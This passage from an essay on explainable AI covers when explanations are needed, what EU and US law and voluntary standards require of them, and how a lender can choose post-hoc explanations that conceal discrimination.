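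On this view, a program that plays Go may need no explanation, because a bad move harms nobody. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which scans its radiologists read first. A radiologist who will read every scan anyway may need only good evidence that the model rarely puts an urgent one last. But if children's scans keep ending up at the bottom of the list, an engineer needs to find out why.

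Afroogh and colleagues could accept all of this, since they also want systems to suit different users and would give the engineer her tools. The two papers disagree more about a doctor deciding whether to believe an opaque model about one unusual patient. Afroogh and colleagues would have her check the output against her own professional standards and avoid post-hoc explanations that may not be faithful to the model. The ICLR paper allows an explanation if it serves her role and the risk justifies it. Researchers could settle the question for a given model by giving some doctors an explanation and others the same amount of time to check the patient's records, then counting how many mistakes each group catches.

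The ICLR paper's approach is more flexible, but knowing that the need for explanation depends on context isn't enough for a hospital to decide what to provide. The paper's point about risk is more useful when combined with the number of tests needed to rule out a failure. If a model's worst likely failure is a delayed scan, the hospital can count delays and certify the model without explaining it. If one failure could kill many people, and nobody can run enough realistic tests to rule it out, tests alone can't justify certifying the model. Developers then need other evidence too, including whatever they can learn from examining the model's internals. If all the evidence together is still too weak, they have no good case for releasing the system.

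## What do law and standards require explanations to achieve?

Even if a bank proved its loan model safe, it would still have to explain a refusal to the applicant in the United States and, in many cases, in the European Union. These laws are partly meant to let people object to decisions, which is hard to do without knowing what a decision was based on. Other rules are meant to inform the staff who work with a system. Two of the documents in the table are voluntary.

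| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they explain | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The organisation responsible, to the person affected | How it used her data to reach an automated decision | Comprehensibility, so that she can contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to organisations that use the system | What the system can do, where it fails, how to read its output | Comprehensibility and safety |
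| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, to the people overseeing the system | Enough to notice faults and override the output | Safety |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Comprehensibility |
| US lending law | The lender, to the applicant | The main reasons for a refusal | Comprehensibility, and safety from discrimination |
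| NIST IR 8312 (voluntary) | The system, to whoever receives its output | Reasons for the output | Comprehensibility and safety |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (voluntary) | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader's objective | Any of the four |

None of the legal duties requires that an explanation make people trust or adopt a system. Those goals appear in the policy behind the rules. The AI Act as a whole, for example, is meant to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

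### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage with less legal force than the articles, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

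The EU's Court of Justice confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

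An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert thought the agency should give her the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account.

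The Court of Justice instead held that CK can demand a concise and easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might meet this standard by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The agency has to explain the calculation however complex it is. If the real assessment differed from the one it had sent her, it also has to explain the difference.

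The Court requires explanations to be both comprehensible and faithful, since a merely plausible explanation would not describe what the agency "actually applied". It says their main purpose is to let people contest the decision, but it gives little guidance on what a short explanation may leave out.

The agency also can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. The GDPR did not permit an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Because the authority or court can see information that CK can't, it may notice if her explanation leaves out something important.

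Organisations can refuse abusive access requests. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, these include requests made only to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices.

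Article 13 of the Act covers what developers ("providers") must tell the organisations that use their systems ("deployers"). A provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A bank could comply with much of this by passing on test results, without explaining any individual decision.

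Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to spot malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. In experiments, explanations barely helped clinicians reject biased advice, so a provider can't assume that adding an explanation will make oversight effective. It would have to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

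Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision seriously affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

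In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had since come out. Developers therefore still have no official technical standard for how transparent a system must be.

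The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it may be of little use to a loan applicant yet, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also points out that high-risk systems in use before the new dates fall within the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a bank's existing model from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

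### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days, and either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rules, stressed in 2022 that lenders can't avoid this duty by using a model too complex to explain.

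When Congress required lenders to explain adverse credit decisions in 1976, a Senate committee said the requirement would discourage discrimination, help applicants learn how to improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes. The first purpose doesn't depend on applicants understanding the explanation, because lenders who know they must explain a decision may make it differently.

But the notice can be very short. According to the official commentary on the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may therefore cite "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough.

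The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. They may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 10 for time in her job. People who only just passed average 24 and 18, so she falls furthest behind them on time in her job. All applicants average 32 and 20, so she falls furthest behind them on income. The lender can truthfully give either as the main reason.

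### The voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, as report IR 8312. The four principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
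- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The second principle concerns comprehensibility, and the third concerns faithfulness. NIST treats the accuracy of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the output because a system can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer. The fourth principle mainly concerns safety. For example, a loan model that nobody has tested on applicants under 21 should decline to score a 19-year-old, even if it could explain the score well.

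The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 starts from the objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users. It describes explanation methods and explains which ones suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. This makes it more useful for choosing a method than for proving that an explanation is good enough.

### Contesting a decision

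Contesting a decision means arguing that it is wrong or unfair and asking for a different one. This requires different information than understanding a model well enough to predict it. The loan applicant might object that the bank recorded her income wrongly, which she could check with a list of the data it used. To object that her postcode shouldn't count, she needs to know that it did and how the bank justifies using it. If she suspects that the model treats women worse than men, she needs figures on many applicants, which no explanation of her own refusal contains.

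A counterfactual explanation is better suited to recourse, which means doing something to get a better result next time. It gives a rejected loan applicant an income to aim for, but it doesn't address whether the bank's rule is justified.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions. For this, people need to know the rules in advance so they can plan around them, and they need to be able to hold decision-makers to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness.

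This interest remains even when a system is safe. Suppose a hiring model selects good employees and treats every group fairly, but its criteria are secret. A candidate might spend two years on a qualification that the model doesn't use. Testing the model for safety, as some scholars recommend for medical AI, would protect her from some bad decisions but wouldn't help her plan her career.

London's objection to giving up accuracy for explanation applies to loans as well as medicine, and is a reason to limit the right where an explainable model would make more mistakes. A regulator can't replace the right by protecting people's interests for them. It can detect discrimination far better than an applicant can, but it doesn't know what she wants to do with her life and can't make her plans.

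### Explanations from an opponent

An explanation can't help someone contest a decision if whoever made the decision has shaped the explanation to prevent that. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative situation, because they all want to find its faults. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one. The applicant may use the bank's explanation against it, so the bank has an incentive to give one that she can't challenge. People who deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to be honest, because they would be trusted less after giving a false explanation. That reason is weaker if the applicant deals with the bank only once.

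Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank doesn't even need to lie. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, so every method of explanation has to choose what to emphasise. They show how the explainer can use these choices:

- **The method:** Four methods explained the same prediction about one person's income, made by the same model. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while another method gave most weight to capital gains.
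- **The counterfactual:** On a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
- **The model:** Two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.
- **The comparison group:** SHAP compares a person with a reference set of other people, and changing that set can shift nearly all the weight from one feature to another.

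An explanation can hide discrimination completely, depending on the comparison group. Suppose a loan model adds up its inputs and gives every woman an extra 10 percentage points of risk. If half of all applicants are women, the average applicant's risk includes 5 of these points, so when the bank compares a woman with all applicants, SHAP correctly attributes the other 5 to her sex. If the bank compares her only with other women, SHAP attributes nothing to her sex, which is also correct because they all have the same 10 extra points.

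An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the model only if she could enter cases and see the outputs. But Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. Even with all the code and training data, she couldn't identify the "correct" explanation, because there isn't one.

They recommend that lawmakers state what they want explanations to achieve, since other methods may achieve it better. For discrimination, they favour tests designed and run by external examiners. If society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, they think the only solution is to ban black-box models and use interpretable ones. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. They warn that examiners would need considerable staff and resources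 to check a large system.

Their experiments show how much freedom companies have to choose a convenient explanation, but not how often they do so. A regulator could limit that freedom by requiring every lender to use the same method and comparison group, much as accounting rules stop companies from choosing whichever method makes their profits look best. It could do this without finding the one correct explanation. This would be only a partial remedy, because lenders could still choose among models.

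Their conclusion that such explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in these situations is also too strong for people who can't test the model themselves. CK could not enter cases into the credit agency's system. But the agency's account of her good credit contradicted the refusal, which gave the Austrian court clear grounds to doubt what the agency had told her. A more careful agency might have avoided the contradiction, so applicants also need an examiner with better access to the system.

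The AI Act provides for something close to this. Authorities that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documents companies keep under the Act and, if these are not enough, ask for the system to be tested. But the Omnibus postponed the duty to draw up technical documentation, so for credit models the authorities may have little to request before December 2027.
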